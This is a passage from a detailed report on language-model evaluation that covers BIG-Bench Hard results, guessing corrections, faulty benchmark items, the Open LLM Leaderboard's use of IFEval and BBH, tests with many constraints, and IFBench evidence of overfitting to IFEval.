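| Tracking shuffled objects | 65% | 25% | 72% |
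| Web of lies | 81% | 54% | 100% |
| Date understanding | 77% | 61% | 84% |
| Snarks | 77% | 70% | 71% |
| Formal fallacies | 91% | 56% | 56% |
| Ruin names | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| Translation errors | 37% | 66% | 61% |
| Average, 11 algorithmic tasks | 64% | 41% | 71% |
| Average, 12 language tasks | 71% | 67% | 74% |
| Average, all 23 tasks | 68% | 55% | 72% |

The average score rose by 17 points, mostly from gains on the algorithmic tasks. The model beat the average human on six tasks when it answered directly and on 15 when it used a chain of thought. So the tasks had seemed harder for language models than they were, partly because evaluators had asked for the answer straight away.

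Written steps help most when a question requires the model to keep track of something, such as who holds which ball, and add little when the answer depends on one judgement. With them, the model gained one point on the sarcasm task and lost six on the task about funny misspellings.

The examples in the prompt account for part of the gain. Li and colleagues also gave text-davinci-003 three examples from other tasks, which showed the format but not how to solve the task at hand. With these examples, chain of thought raised the average only from 50% to 55%. GPT-4 depended less on the examples. Chain of thought raised its average from 69% to 88% with examples from the same task and from 67% to 81% with examples from other tasks. This suggests that a weaker model gets much of its method from the solved examples, while a stronger model can more often solve a task without being shown how.

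The gain also differs between models. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the original 2022 results and noticed that Codex benefited more than InstructGPT (also from OpenAI) or Google's PaLM. Codex gained most on the algorithmic tasks and sometimes got worse on the language tasks.

Some of the official examples contained mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues found them in the prompts for three tasks. The worked solution for multi-step arithmetic turned −41 × −3 into −61 × −3 and still gave 123, which is the right answer to the first product but not the second. The navigation example had a wrong coordinate, and the one for web of lies misspelled a name. Suzgun and colleagues confirmed the errors and accepted the corrections. (Schaeffer and colleagues went on to test examples with deliberately invalid reasoning, which also helped.)

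A model that can learn from faulty examples may not use its own written steps. Jia and Mu tested this on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, put an error into one step, removed the steps after it and made the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 40.9% of the time on BBH, so the written steps seem to have more influence on BBH. Within BBH, the rate ranged from 16.2% on sarcasm to 96.8% on geometric shapes.

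The BBH figure is probably too high. Human annotators reclassified 40% of one group of continuations that a simple rule had classed as wrong, finding that the model had ignored the error and answered correctly. But even if 40% of all the BBH failures were misclassified, about 25% of the continuations would still have gone wrong, far more than on GSM8K.

A Python interpreter helped text-davinci-003 even more than a chain of thought. Li and colleagues had the model write code, ran the lines that Python could execute and used the model to supply the results of the rest. The average on the algorithmic tasks rose to 95%, with 100% on Boolean expressions, brackets, shapes, arithmetic and shuffled objects. Evidently the model could write correct programs for these questions and had been failing at carrying out the steps. The average on the language tasks stayed at 74%.

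### How much guessing earns

Kearns lists the number of options for the 19 tasks in the leaderboard data, including the eight with only two:

| Options | Tasks | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Boolean expressions, causal judgement, formal fallacies, hyperbaton, navigate, snarks, sports understanding, web of lies | 50% |
| 3 | Disambiguation QA | 33.3% |
| 4 | Temporal sequences | 25% |
| 5 | Penguins in a table | 20% |
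| 6 | Date understanding, movie recommendation, ruin names | 16.7% |
| 7 | Logical deduction, tracking shuffled objects | 14.3% |
| 11 | Geometric shapes | 9.1% |
| 18 | Reasoning about coloured objects | 5.6% |
| 19 | Object counting | 5.3% |

The mean over the 19 tasks is 30.4%. This is slightly too low because the two tasks with seven options also have smaller versions that are easier to guess, but correcting for that adds less than a percentage point. Li and colleagues give 26% for all 23 tasks, which include some, such as word sorting, where random guessing scores almost nothing.

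A simple correction takes guessing into account. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. Its score will then be

score = k + (1 − k) × c

and solving for k gives

k = (score − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 65% on a test with a chance baseline of 30% becomes (0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 50%. A score at the chance baseline becomes 0%, and a perfect score stays 100%.

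The correction matters most when comparing tasks with different numbers of options. With a chain of thought, text-davinci-003 scored 56% on formal fallacies and 60% on temporal sequences. After correction, the scores are (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 12%, and (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 47%. The model was barely better than chance at judging arguments, while the average human rater got 91% of them right.

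Kearns builds the same baseline into a formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β)])

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the ability of the person or model, β is the difficulty of the question and α is how sharply the question separates weak test-takers from strong ones. As ability falls, the fraction approaches zero and p approaches c, so even the weakest model gets some questions right. Subtracting c from p and dividing by 1 − c leaves the part that depends on ability.

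The correction assumes that a model either works out the answer or picks at random from all the options. But a model may rule out three of six options and pick from the rest, which doubles its chance of being right. Its score can also fall below the baseline if the scoring program can't find an answer in its output. The correction also doesn't make tasks equally hard. The Open LLM Leaderboard's BBH scores include an adjustment meant to account for difficulty, but Kearns found in an earlier analysis that large differences between tasks remained.

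### Shortcuts, short questions and wrong labels

A model can answer some questions without the reasoning the task is meant to test. Kazemi and colleagues give an example from geometric shapes, where the model reads drawing commands and names the resulting shape. Whenever a question has three L commands, which draw straight lines, the answer is a triangle, so a model can count the Ls instead of picturing the shape. Counting also works on the sample question in Kearns's thesis, which has eight L commands and the answer "octagon". But a model can't distinguish a kite from a rectangle by counting, since both have four sides.

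The date question from earlier also has a shortcut. All six options fall on the 14th of a month, and only one is in 1937. A model could pick that option by matching the year, without subtracting ten from 24 or knowing when Christmas Eve is.

It is hard to say how much such shortcuts have raised scores, but they did not make the shapes task easy for every strong model. Cohen and Cohen found that a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored only 53.3% on it with a chain of thought, its lowest score on any task.

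Kazemi and colleagues also criticise the questions as too short and too simple. The questions average about 700 characters, roughly a paragraph, whereas many real problems involve long documents. Most need only a few steps, like the three swaps in the ball example, and one line of Python can solve any of the Boolean expressions. Suzgun and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for the models of 2022, which failed well before reaching ten or twenty steps.

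Other items are faulty. One of Kearns's sample questions asks for a film like *Star Wars* and *The Big Lebowski*, and its first two options, "Tetsuo" and "the Ironman", are halves of a single title. The correct option is still *The Princess Bride*, so the mistake does little more than change the odds of a lucky guess. A worse example is a sports question that asks whether it is plausible that the basketball player Bam Adebayo scored in the Western Conference Finals. The correct answer is listed as yes, but when BBH came out, Adebayo had played only for Miami, a team in the Eastern Conference. The listed answer seems to depend only on whether the player and the action belong to the same sport, so a model could lose the point by using more detailed knowledge of basketball.

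In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked three of the tasks more systematically. They gave 200 questions from each to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed nine object counting questions (4.5%) as badly written and found no faults in logical deduction or navigation. These counts are minimums, because the method misses a faulty question if every model agrees with the key.

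Bad questions caused only about 24% of the errors on object counting and none on the other two tasks. Even after the clean-up, only three of the 24 model versions that Vendrow and colleagues tested in January 2025 made no errors on any of the three tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview miscounted 15 of the 191 remaining lists. Seven models failed a logical deduction question about a car show with three vehicles. The minivan is the second-newest and older than the tractor, so the tractor must be the newest, but all seven chose the motorcycle.

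These low fault rates cannot be assumed to hold for the whole benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues point out that programs generated the questions in these three tasks, which leaves little room for wrong labels. Tasks that depend on human judgement are more doubtful. The key for causal judgement records what a typical person would say. In one question, a man sets out to shoot his neighbour, but his hand slips and the bullet hits the neighbour after bouncing off a boulder. The answer in the key is that he did not shoot the neighbour intentionally, but a model that disagrees has not necessarily reasoned badly.

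### Saturation above 90%

By January 2024, GPT-4 had scored 88% with a chain of thought and 91% with the help of Python. According to Kazemi and colleagues, by the time the strongest models passed 90%, they were near perfect on many of the tasks, and developers had stopped including BBH in their reports. The Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025, and its creators said that its six benchmarks, including BBH and IFEval, had become obsolete as models improved at reasoning and at acting as agents.

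Scores can differ widely between tasks even when the average is near 90%. The Claude Sonnet model that Cohen and Cohen tested averaged 85.5% with a chain of thought. It got every question right on web of lies, temporal sequences and shuffled objects, but scored below 65% on shapes, formal fallacies, brackets and causal judgement. Those four tasks account for almost half of the points it lost. A later model could therefore raise its average by several points just by learning to close brackets and name shapes.

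Sampling error is a smaller problem than on IFEval because BBH has 12 times as many questions. At a score of 90%, the standard error is about 0.4 points if the questions are treated as independent, so a two-point lead is unlikely to be luck. But the lead might come from a few bracket puzzles, or from questions such as the one about Adebayo, where the better-informed answer is marked wrong.

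## Why later evaluations copied the two designs

IFEval and BBH were both part of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran from 2023 to 2025. Hugging Face started it after its researchers tried to compare several published models and could not reproduce their scores. Developers often released no code, and many had chosen prompts or settings that favoured their own model. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same way. Hugging Face announced a second version in June 2024 in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which reported that the first had drawn more than two million visitors in ten months.

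### Why the leaderboard chose IFEval and BBH

By then the first version's benchmarks were wearing out. Models had reached the human baseline on three of them. Some had trained on questions from two others, which had found their way into popular training sets. One benchmark also had a faulty setting that cut answers off at a colon, so wordy models lost points. Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks with six new ones. Fourrier, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let’s make it steep again*, a draft of the announcement, list the reasons for each choice:

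| Benchmark | Content | Reasons for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Constraints that a program can check | Wide use, unambiguous scoring, agreement with human preferences |
| BBH | 23 reasoning tasks | Wide use, answers that are easy to extract, agreement with human preferences |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest competition problems in the set | Wide use, fixed answer format, a specific skill of interest |
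| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions with ten options | Human review, recent release |
| GPQA | Expert-level science questions | Human review, restricted access to the questions |
| MuSR | Long puzzles, such as murder mysteries | Recent release, a specific skill of interest |

Other benchmarks were new or had restricted access, which was meant to limit contamination. IFEval and BBH were both public, and BBH was already two years old. The team seems to have accepted the risk of contamination because the tests were familiar and simple to score.

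Agreement with human preferences means that models with high scores also tend to do well when people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Hugging Face reported this for BBH and MMLU-Pro, which also correlated well with each other. The correlation is harder to interpret for IFEval. Its format favours models trained to chat, as the announcement acknowledged, and voters probably favour them too. IFEval scores could therefore agree with the votes even if voters cared little about constraints on form.

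Fourrier and colleagues wanted to add several more benchmarks to the leaderboard, including MT-Bench, but they had limited computing power, so they left out every benchmark that needs an LLM judge to grade the answers. The 4,576 models on the leaderboard at its close would have written roughly 2.5 million answers to IFEval's 541 prompts. If a judge had to read 1,000 tokens per answer, the input alone would have cost between $370 and $12,400 at the list prices of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested. A company could afford that for one benchmark, but the leaderboard ran on the spare capacity of a research cluster.

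### Six scores on one scale

The leaderboard ranked models by their average over the six benchmarks. A plain average would have been misleading because the benchmarks have different chance baselines, so Hugging Face applied the correction for guessing described in the section on BBH, on a scale from 0 to 100. This left IFEval scores unchanged, because the team treated the chance baseline as zero wherever a model writes its own answer. The correction also changes the weight of each test in the average. One extra raw point adds two normalised points on a task with two options, 1.2 on a task with six, and one on IFEval.

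The announcement illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. Applying the correction, and counting any score below chance as zero, gives these results:

| Model | Written-answer test | Two-option test | Raw average | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 25 | 5 |

Model A leads on the raw average only because its guesses were luckier. The announcement gives slightly different normalised figures but the same order. That order depends on counting scores below chance as zero. Otherwise, B's 40 would become −20 and its average −5, and A would stay ahead.

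Normalisation also changed which two tests looked hardest, from MATH and MMLU-Pro to MATH and GPQA. Most models had scored little better than chance on GPQA. The best model at launch, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, averaged 43.02, so the new set left plenty of room for improvement.

The leaderboard closed on 13 March 2025, when its creators judged its six benchmarks obsolete. Its two versions had together evaluated more than 11,000 models, according to *OpenEvals*, the page of Hugging Face's evaluation team. The next day, the Hugging Face user burtenshaw pointed readers to more specialised leaderboards, including one for agents. A commenter objected that the old leaderboard had only needed new datasets every few months.

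### What rule-based scoring offered

Kazemi and colleagues give three reasons for BBH's success. It was hard even for the best models of its time, a few simple rules could check the answers to all of its very different tasks, and it covered a wide range of reasoning skills. They consider the last reason perhaps the most important and count 11 broad skills, including humour, causal understanding, geometry and arithmetic. BBH's difficulty was the first of these advantages to disappear. Their successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, keeps the breadth and simple scoring but replaces each task with a harder one.

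Simple scoring saves later developers the expense of a judge. It also means they don't have to trust one, which matters more as prompts get more complicated. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) puts up to 12 constraints in one prompt and uses a program to check each of them. An LLM judge would have to keep track of the same 12 constraints as the model it grades, and Vasileva argues that judges struggle in the same cases where models fail most. A word counter works equally well however many other constraints the prompt contains.

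Fixed rules also give the same answer the same score every time, so outsiders can check published scores. Kazemi and colleagues cite this as an advantage over rankings that private organisations run. Scores remain comparable only if the rules don't change. Hugging Face kept to a single version of a public evaluation program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, and people who updated the program began to get different scores for the same models.

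A scoring rule can also repeat the same error thousands of times. The leaderboard's mathematics test required answers to end with a set sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Many models wrote correct answers in another form, often in a box, and got no credit. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when Hugging Face replaced the checker and re-evaluated all 3,751 models then on the leaderboard, the models gained an average of 61 problems out of 1,324, or 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek's, and some models rose by 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

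These errors penalised particular families of models for their style, so they would not average out over many questions. But users found the problem by comparing scores and reading outputs, and the fix took three lines of code. A similar bias in an LLM judge would be harder to diagnose and correct.

Another attraction is that anyone can add a rule. Vasileva's test has 36 types of constraint, 11 more than IFEval, and IFBench has more still. Writing a checker is easy, but Vasileva also had to choose suitable settings for each constraint, test it on models and find out which others it could be combined with. A constraint that fixes the number of sentences, the number of words and their order would conflict with so many others that it would distort the prompts that have long lists of constraints.

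Results from rule-based tests also break down by type, which helps developers find out what a model is bad at. Kazemi and colleagues kept BBH's division into separate tasks for this reason. But an overall score can hide this detail. The Open LLM Leaderboard displayed a single figure for BBH, so Kearns had to recover the scores for each task from the raw results.

The leaderboard's popularity also led some developers to build models for it by merging existing ones, in a few cases through more than 20 steps. Fourrier and colleagues noticed that choosing which models to merge by their benchmark scores seemed to raise the merged models' scores on the same benchmarks without making them better in real use, though they said this needed more research. If they are right, this is overfitting to a benchmark.

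*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls the combination of short text questions and easily graded answers obsolete. It proposes giving up at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading and the superiority of human experts. Giving up any one of these except easy grading would leave room for rule-based scoring.

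### New questions, languages and conversations

*LiveBench* (2024) drew on both IFEval and BBH, and regularly replaces its questions to address contamination. In its instruction-following tasks, a model might have to summarise or simplify a recent news article while obeying constraints from IFEval. Its reasoning tasks include a harder version of BBH's web of lies task. Every question has an answer or a constraint that a program can check.

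A model cannot have memorised answers about articles published after its training. But refreshing the questions with new articles gives little protection against overfitting to IFEval's constraint types, because those types stay the same.

*M-IFEval* (2025) covers French, Spanish and Japanese. Some of IFEval's checkers depend on English, so translating the prompts would not have been enough. Japanese has no capital letters, so rules about capitalization don't apply, and it usually has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter fails. M-IFEval therefore combines general constraints with ones specific to each language, such as rules about which Japanese script to use. The scoring method stays the same, but writing the checkers requires knowing the language well.

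*MM-IFEval-Pro* extends IFEval's approach to prompts with images. A checker can count the words in a caption but not verify that the caption matches the picture.

*Multi-IF* (2024) turns IFEval's single prompts into three-turn conversations in eight languages. Each turn adds instructions, and the earlier ones still apply. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 87.7% on the first turn and 70.7% on the third. Much of the drop may come from the added instructions rather than from the model forgetting earlier ones, since the ComplexIF results showed no detectable effect of conversation length.

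*Inverse IFEval* (2025) also tests whether models follow instructions, but it uses an LLM judge instead of rule-based scoring. Its instructions, such as writing code without comments or text with deliberate flaws, go against a model's training habits. A program can check code for comments fairly easily, but deciding whether a text has the right kind of flaw is much harder. Using a judge allows a wider range of instructions, but it also makes the scores depend on a model's judgment, which IFEval was designed to avoid.

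### Many constraints at once

The calculation used earlier for IFEval's prompts with three constraints extends to longer lists. A model that meets each constraint independently with probability p will meet all k of them with probability p^k, so small differences in p become large ones as k grows:

| Accuracy per constraint | 1 constraint | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
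| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Models that score 95% and 99% on prompts with one constraint are 30 points apart on prompts with ten. Adding constraints is therefore an easy way to separate models that have saturated IFEval. A model can be close to perfect on IFEval and still fail 40% of prompts with ten constraints.

Vasileva tested how well this prediction holds by varying k from 1 to 12. A program generated the prompts from the 36 types of constraint and rejected combinations that no answer could satisfy, which was about 32% of them at k = 4 and 98% at k = 12. One sample prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy with four constraints:

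- It must not contain the letter "e".
- It must have exactly three paragraphs, each with at least two sentences.
- No word may be longer than eight characters.
- It must include the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

The settings came from the same ranges at every k, and the constraints were in random order, so that longer lists would be harder only because they were longer. Fifteen models answered the prompts, which gave 369,753 checks in total.

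With one constraint, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time on average. With eight, they met 40.7% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of cases. Complete successes fell below 4% at nine constraints and below 2% at 11. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, dropped below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

The simple prediction looks excellent at first. Raising the one-constraint score to the eighth power gives 0.707⁸, or 6.2%, very close to the observed 5.7%. But the calculation assumes that p stays at 70.7%, and it does not. Vasileva found that accuracy on individual constraints fell steadily as the list grew:

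accuracy per constraint = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint cut the average to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the averages for prompts with nine to 12 constraints with a mean error of 0.2 percentage points.

With the lower accuracy measured at k = 8, the prediction becomes 0.407⁸, or less than 0.1%. The models did far better, apparently mainly because the average combines very different models and constraints. Suppose one model meets each constraint 80% of the time and another never meets any. Their average accuracy is 40%, which would predict a success rate of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. But the first model meets all eight constraints in 0.8⁸, or 17%, of its answers, so the two together succeed 8.4% of the time. The close match with 6.2% was therefore partly a coincidence, because the mixture of models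 offset the fall in accuracy.

A result below p^k can mean that each constraint is harder to meet when there are others, or that some constraints conflict. A result above p^k can come from a mixture of strong and weak models, or from constraints that tend to be met or missed together. Readers cannot tell from the total score alone which of these explanations apply.

Vasileva therefore measured how often pairs of constraints failed together, using a correlation coefficient that is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. She calculated it separately for each model and each number of constraints to avoid the mixing problem. The mean over 601 pairs was 0.067, and 54% of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. Only one pair had a negative correlation, which is what would result if meeting one constraint made a model more likely to break the other. In the pairs with the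 highest correlations, around 0.5, both constraints depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences will fail every constraint that relies on the sentence count.

This is good evidence against the idea that models fail because particular constraints clash. It is weaker evidence that failures are independent in every model, because the figure for each pair is a median across models and can miss a few unusual ones. The models do differ a great deal:

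| Model | Single constraints met | All constraints met | Falls below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1 |

Llama 3.1 405B met more individual constraints than Gemini 3.1 Pro but completed less than a third as many prompts. Gemini's failures must have been concentrated in fewer answers. Formatting may be part of the reason. Models had to put their final answer between two tags, and Gemini did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the checkers read the whole response, including any reasoning, so one answer could fail several constraints at once.

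As prompts included more constraints, accuracy fell twice as fast on those governing structure, such as the number of sentences or paragraphs, as on those governing vocabulary. Models avoided a forbidden word 89.7% of the time, and this rate hardly changed as constraints were added. Accuracy fell much faster on constraints that a model has to track throughout the answer, such as limits on word length. Models often came close to meeting these, which suggests that they could interpret the instruction but not follow it consistently.

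Vasileva also included 444 prompts with contradictory constraints, such as avoiding the letter "e" while using the word "telephone". No model passed any of them, whereas IFEval's loose scoring can pass an answer to an impossible prompt.

Attempts to help the models had limited success. Asking them to plan before writing made no consistent difference. When asked to check and revise its answer, GPT-5.5 fell below 50% at eight constraints instead of seven, but Claude 4.7 Opus did not improve. Giving a model five attempts and counting the best one helped more. With this method, Claude 4.6 Opus fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

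Even so, five attempts helped much less than they would have if they were independent. A model that succeeds on one attempt with probability q would then succeed at least once in five with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁵, so a 20% success rate would rise to 67%. For the three models that Vasileva tested this way, the largest gains were 22 to 24 points, while the formula predicted largest gains of 51 to 54. A model that fails a prompt once is evidently likely to fail it again, so extra attempts cannot make up for low accuracy on the individual constraints.

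## IFBench: the same test with rules the models had not seen

A model may score high on IFEval because it follows constraints well in general, or only because it has learned IFEval's 25 types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), at the Allen Institute for AI, introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* to distinguish between these explanations. IFBench keeps IFEval's format but uses 58 new types of constraint. They also released IFTrain, a separate list of 29 new types for training.

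### The new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues collected some of the constraints from people who use language models and wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. They kept those that a short Python program can check, in seven groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 9 | Mention at least a given number of people's names |
| Ratio | 5 | Keep a balance of statements, questions and exclamations |
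| Words | 13 | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet |
| Sentence | 3 | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last |
| Format | 14 | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Copy | 3 | Repeat the request with a different first word, without answering it |
| Custom | 11 | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order |

The constraints range from trivial to very awkward. One custom prompt, "Count from 10 to 50 but only print multiples of 7", requires just six numbers. A ratio constraint, "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences", takes some planning, since an answer with six statements needs exactly three questions.

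A much harder rule is "Use only words with lengths that are prime numbers." The sentence "We saw the river" passes, because its words have two, three, three and five letters. The rule forbids "a" and "I", because 1 is not a prime number, and four-letter words such as "with", "that" and "from". A model has to check the length of every word, and on most subjects it can't follow the rule in normal English.

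The custom prompts are complete tasks. Pyatkin and colleagues made the other prompts by attaching constraints to requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used requests left out of WildChat's public release, so models were unlikely to have trained on them. Annotators then checked that each constraint suited its request, because a rule about code makes no sense in a request for a summary.

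IFBench has 300 prompts and uses the same strict and loose scoring as IFEval. In another version, the model gets a request and an existing answer, and must rewrite the answer to meet a constraint.

### The gap in mid-2025

When IFBench came out, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. On IFBench, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better than most.

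The number of constraints per prompt does not explain the gap. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 305 of IFEval's prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three. On IFBench, 256 have one and 44 have two. If a model meets each constraint independently with probability p, its prompt-level scores will be

IFEval = (305p + 179p² + 57p³) / 541

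IFBench = (256p + 44p²) / 300

With p = 87%, the model would score 81% on IFEval and 85% on IFBench. It would score 50% on IFBench if it met only 54% of the constraints. So the models had far more trouble with the new constraints than the old ones, and the raw scores slightly understate the difference.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting to IFEval's small set of constraints. They point out that the report on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B describes training prompts that combine synthetic instructions with IFEval's constraint types, which is direct evidence that at least one developer trained on IFEval's list.

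NVIDIA kept doing this. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a training set whose prompts have one to ten constraints derived from IFEval's list. The developers added 60,000 of their own prompts, pairing real user requests with constraints from the same list.

The evidence about other companies is weaker. Pyatkin and colleagues say that developers most often improve instruction following with synthetic data made for that purpose, but few reports describe the data in detail. The paper doesn't show what data GPT-4.1 or Claude was trained on.

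The gap could also exist simply because the new constraints are harder. Avoiding commas is easier than using only words of prime length, even for someone who has never tried either. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging constraints, so even a model that had practised neither list would probably do worse on IFBench. Comparing the two scores can't show how much of the gap comes from novelty and how much from difficulty.

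### How IF-RLVR works

Training experiments can do this better, because researchers can change what a model is trained on without changing the test. Pyatkin and colleagues used a method they call IF-RLVR, which trains models to follow constraints through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

They took requests from a public training set and appended constraints from IFEval and IFTrain, usually several at once. A list of known conflicts kept contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and checkers score every answer:

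reward = Σ v_i × m_i × w_i

Here v_i is the checker's result for constraint i, and m_i and w_i are a multiplier and a weight that can make some constraints count for more. If each v_i is 1 or 0 and every m_i and w_i is 1, the reward is the number of constraints met. An answer that meets two of three constraints then gets a reward of 2, so the model receives partial credit.

The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares the answers to the same prompt with one another. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who used it for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, give the usual formula:

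A_j = (r_j − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answer j more likely if A_j is positive and less likely if A_j is negative. Suppose a prompt has one constraint and four of the 16 answers meet it. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A_j is about +1.7 for each answer that meets the constraint and about −0.6 for each answer that doesn't.

If all 16 answers to a prompt fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Yang and colleagues filter out such prompts, along with those where every answer succeeds. The method can therefore only improve a model on constraints it already meets some of the time.

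### What the training achieved

IF-RLVR raised scores on both benchmarks:

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO version) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
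| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

Tülu and OLMo are open models from the Allen Institute. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The base models have no "before" scores because they had not yet been trained to respond to users.

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for Tülu 3 8B, a rise from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. The starting figures are for the finished Tülu 3 model, but the training started from the DPO version. The 45.9 seems to be a mistake, since the detailed results give 44.6 for Tülu and 45.9 for Qwen. Either way, the gain on IFBench is at least 15 points.

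Yoon and colleagues repeated the training with the released data, which contains 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. They used Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, though the models' answers to the underlying requests got worse.

A higher IFEval score did not always come with a higher IFBench score. Pyatkin and colleagues directly trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tülu 3 8B is built on, and it ended four points lower than Tülu on IFEval but 9.5 points higher on IFBench. They attribute the higher IFBench score to reasoning, since they had prompted the base models to think before answering. These models could also write five times as much text as Tülu during training.

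Training on prompts that combined several constraints improved performance on both benchmarks. Models trained with up to five or six constraints per prompt did better than those trained with up to three, even though no IFBench prompt has more than two.

### Results that bear on novelty

Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu on all 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the number of IFEval types made less difference to the IFBench score. IFEval was equally hard in every run, so the extra points must have come from practising its types. This is good evidence that training on IFEval's list raises IFEval scores more than it improves the general skill.

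A comparison of training methods points the same way. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the DPO version of Tülu further on one set of prompts, once with more DPO and once with checker rewards:

| Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| Checker rewards | 89.65 | 30.6 |

The checker rewards added ten points on IFEval but only 1.3 on IFBench. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have concluded that the second model was much better at following constraints.

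Another experiment kept IFEval's constraint types but changed the numbers used in training. For example, a model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on ranges that didn't overlap with the test's consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

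But the lower scores may come partly from easier training and not only from new numbers. Most answers have fewer than 30 sentences anyway, so a model could earn the reward for "at most 30" without learning to count. To meet a limit of five, it would have to keep track of how many sentences it had written.

Pyatkin and colleagues also removed groups of IFEval constraints from the training data, one group at a time. Removing the length or keyword group lowered the IFEval score most. Removing the change-of-case or detectable-format group made little difference, with a score of 89.65%.

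Part of the reason is that some groups had more room to improve than others. Before the training, Tülu scored 68.6% on length and 79.3% on keywords, but 94.2% on the constraints labelled "detectable". Case also had room to improve, since Tülu's score on it rose from 82.9% to 92.0% when the training covered every group. If removing the case group barely matters, the model may have learned the skill from other constraints, or too few prompts may involve case for a loss to show in the total score.

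These experiments support a weaker version of the overfitting claim. Practice on the right types and numbers raises IFEval scores, but some skills seem to carry over to groups the model has not practised.

### Results that bear on difficulty

If novelty were the only problem, models should find all the new constraints about equally hard. They don't. Mehta and Chen (2026) tested NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. Their results by group can be set beside those of Pyatkin and colleagues:

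| Group | Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | Tülu after IF-RLVR | Qwen2.5 7B base after IF-RLVR | Nemotron 3.5 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 45.3 | 53.1 | 67.7 | 85.7 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 81.8 |
| Sentence | 13.3 | 36.7 | 71.1 | 72.1 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 57.0 |
| Custom | – | – | – | 78.4 |
| Ratio | – | – | – | 67.4 |
| Copy | – | – | – | 41.7 |

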